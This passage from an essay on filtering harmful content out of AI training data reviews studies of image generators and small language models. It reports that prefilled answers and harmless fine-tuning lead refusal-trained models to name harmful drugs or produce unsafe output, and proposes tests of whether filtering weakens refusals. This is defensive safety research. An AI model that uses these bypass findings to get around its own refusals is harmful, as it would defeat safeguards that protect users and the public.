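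Image generators show how far such a filter can go. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same model on collections of about 8 million images that differed in their share of unsafe ones, then had each version produce 10,000 images, nine tenths of them from prompts designed to draw out unsafe content:

| Unsafe images in the training data | Unsafe images produced |
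|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% (the original collection) | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Removing every unsafe image from the original collection therefore cut unsafe output by only about a fifth. A stricter filter, which discarded every image flagged by at least one of four classifiers, still left 13.6 per cent of output unsafe. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that the model assembles unsafe pictures from harmless parts. Fine-tuning the cleanest model on a small set of safe photographs raised its unsafe output by 8.7 percentage points, much as fine-tuning on maths problems had weakened the language models' refusals. The filter did not measurably lower image quality. Nobody trained these models to refuse, so the experiment can't show whether filtering makes such training harder.

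These results make the claim about dispositions look too strong. Filtering can weaken a tendency, as it did even in the untreated C4 model, but much of the tendency remains.

The claim about knowledge also needs a condition. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built an artificial world of drugs and their effects and trained small, 135-million-weight models on sentences about it. They treated a sentence as harmful only if it started from an injury and named a drug that causes it, such as "heart failure can be caused by drug B". They kept sentences that started from the drug, such as "drug B leads to heart failure", because patients need to know about side effects.

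After removing the harmful sentences, the researchers trained the models to refuse requests for ways to hurt someone. All the models refused when asked directly. But when the researchers supplied the start of the answer, the filtered model named a suitable drug 30.6 per cent of the time, rising to 43.2 per cent after harmless fine-tuning. It had inferred the missing sentences by reversing those that remained. Removing every mention of a harmful effect stopped this almost completely, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5 to 53.9 per cent.

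This doesn't contradict O'Brien and colleagues, whose filter removes a whole subject instead of one way of phrasing it. It does suggest that a filter keeps out whatever a model can't rebuild from the remaining text, which is a better dividing line than the one between knowledge and dispositions. An unusual laboratory method is therefore a good target for filtering. A drug's misuse is a poor target if the corpus still describes the drug's side effects, and rudeness is a poor target because a model could rebuild it from almost any text.

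Li, Tang and colleagues also found a way to teach models to recognise harmful content without restoring the harmful text. They inserted a short verdict, safe or unsafe, after each passage of the filtered training data. The two attacks then succeeded 7.6 and 2.2 per cent of the time, and accuracy on harmless questions was 75.0 per cent. In a test on real web pages, models with 1.7 billion weights also resisted attacks better when trained with verdicts than when trained on the same pages without them. If the method works in larger models, a developer might avoid much of the penalty that the 4chan experiment suggests.

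### What would refute the distinction

The claim that knowledge filters avoid the penalty would fail if such a filter made refusals weaker. Researchers could test this by giving filtered and unfiltered versions of a biology model the same refusal training, fine-tuning both on maths problems, and then asking each for help with a dangerous task while supplying the relevant passage. Without the passage, a filtered model might comply but produce nonsense, which would be a failure to refuse but not very dangerous. If the filtered model complied more often, the filter would have weakened its refusals.

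The claim about dispositions would be wrong if, at several model sizes, models trained on data filtered for toxicity stayed less toxic than unfiltered ones after the same post-training and a round of harmless fine-tuning. So far the evidence comes from models with at most a few billion parameters, and the two experiments that started the debate used very different filters. Training one series of models with light, moderate and severe filtering would show whether any removal of harmful text causes the penalty, or only the removal of nearly everything that mentions harm.

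### Damage to nearby subjects

A filter on medicine should leave knowledge of biology intact, but the two subjects share facts as well as vocabulary. Glarou and Jaggi measured the damage by the probability a model gives to the correct answer to a question. The table shows how much the error rose in their largest models, compared with a model trained on unfiltered data. The last column divides the increase for biology by the increase for medicine, so a lower figure means a more selective method.

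| Method | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects | Biology ÷ medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filter | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 35% |
| Token removal | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 | 33% |
| Document filter, then unlearning | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 | 24% |
| Document filter with active suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 14% |

The document filter did about a third as much damage to biology as to medicine, and almost none to other subjects. The ratio of biology damage to medicine damage showed no steady trend with model size. With active suppression, in which the model also takes occasional training steps away from the removed documents, the ratio fell from 26 per cent in the smallest model to 14 per cent in the largest.

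In the table, token removal looks no more selective than document filtering. Rathi and Radford found that token removal spared biology better, but they compared filters that had done equal damage to medicine, and measured how well the models predicted biology papers. In the table, token removal did more than twice as much damage to medicine as the document filter. That may explain the different results, if the last part of a subject is the hardest to remove without harming related subjects.

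Other teams have reported little or no damage of this kind. Rathi and Radford saw only a slight drop in biology on multiple-choice tests, and Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found no significant drop in ordinary biology or chemistry. Part of the difference is in the tests, because a model can lose some knowledge without its multiple-choice score changing. Suppose it gives the right answer a probability of 40 per cent and each of three wrong answers 20 per cent. If filtering lowers the right answer to 31 per cent and raises the others to 23, the model still picks correctly. Another part of the difference is that Glarou and Jaggi removed a fifth of all tokens, far more than most developers would.

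The measured loss also depends on which neighbouring subject is tested. O'Brien and colleagues tested ordinary biology with high-school and college questions. They left virology and medical genetics out of their tests of harmless knowledge because those subjects overlap so much with the dangerous material. That is reasonable for checking whether the filter harms unrelated abilities, but a vaccine researcher would notice the damage first in virology. They also replaced some of the removed documents with scientific ones that the classifier had approved, which would have softened any loss. An assessor should ask for results on the closest legitimate subject, and for the probability of correct answers as well as the score.

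### What a ruler loses and a developer can keep

Chinese leaders who silence complaints lose information about which local officials are failing. They lose more when fear stops residents from writing complaints than when censors delete them. If a censor deletes a complaint about a corrupt mayor, someone has at least read it and could pass it on, though a mayor who controls the local censors can make sure that nobody does. A complaint that residents are too frightened to write leaves no trace. This is another reason for rulers to use fear sparingly.

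A ruler who censors for ten years can't recover the complaints that people were afraid to write, but a developer who filters training data still has the removed documents and can use them. Glarou and Jaggi used some of the medical web pages they had removed to suppress what the model had learned from the rest of the corpus, and Maini and colleagues turned the worst web pages into examples of refusal. A developer could also train a separate monitor on the removed documents to watch for requests that the filtered model doesn't understand well enough to recognise. If the filter was a mistake, the developer can restore the text and train again. Tice and colleagues report that one training run for a model with 6.9 billion weights takes about 20,000 processor-hours, which is expensive but possible.

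Developers can still mistake a lack of unsafe output for safety. Friedrich and colleagues found that about 1 per cent of images generated from ordinary prompts were unsafe, however contaminated the training data had been. Maini and colleagues saw almost no difference between their models after training them to refuse, until they fine-tuned the models on maths. A developer who tests a filtered model only before further fine-tuning, with ordinary prompts and no search tool, will probably conclude that the filter had no drawbacks. Testing it again after harmless fine-tuning, and with the removed text supplied, would show whether that is true.
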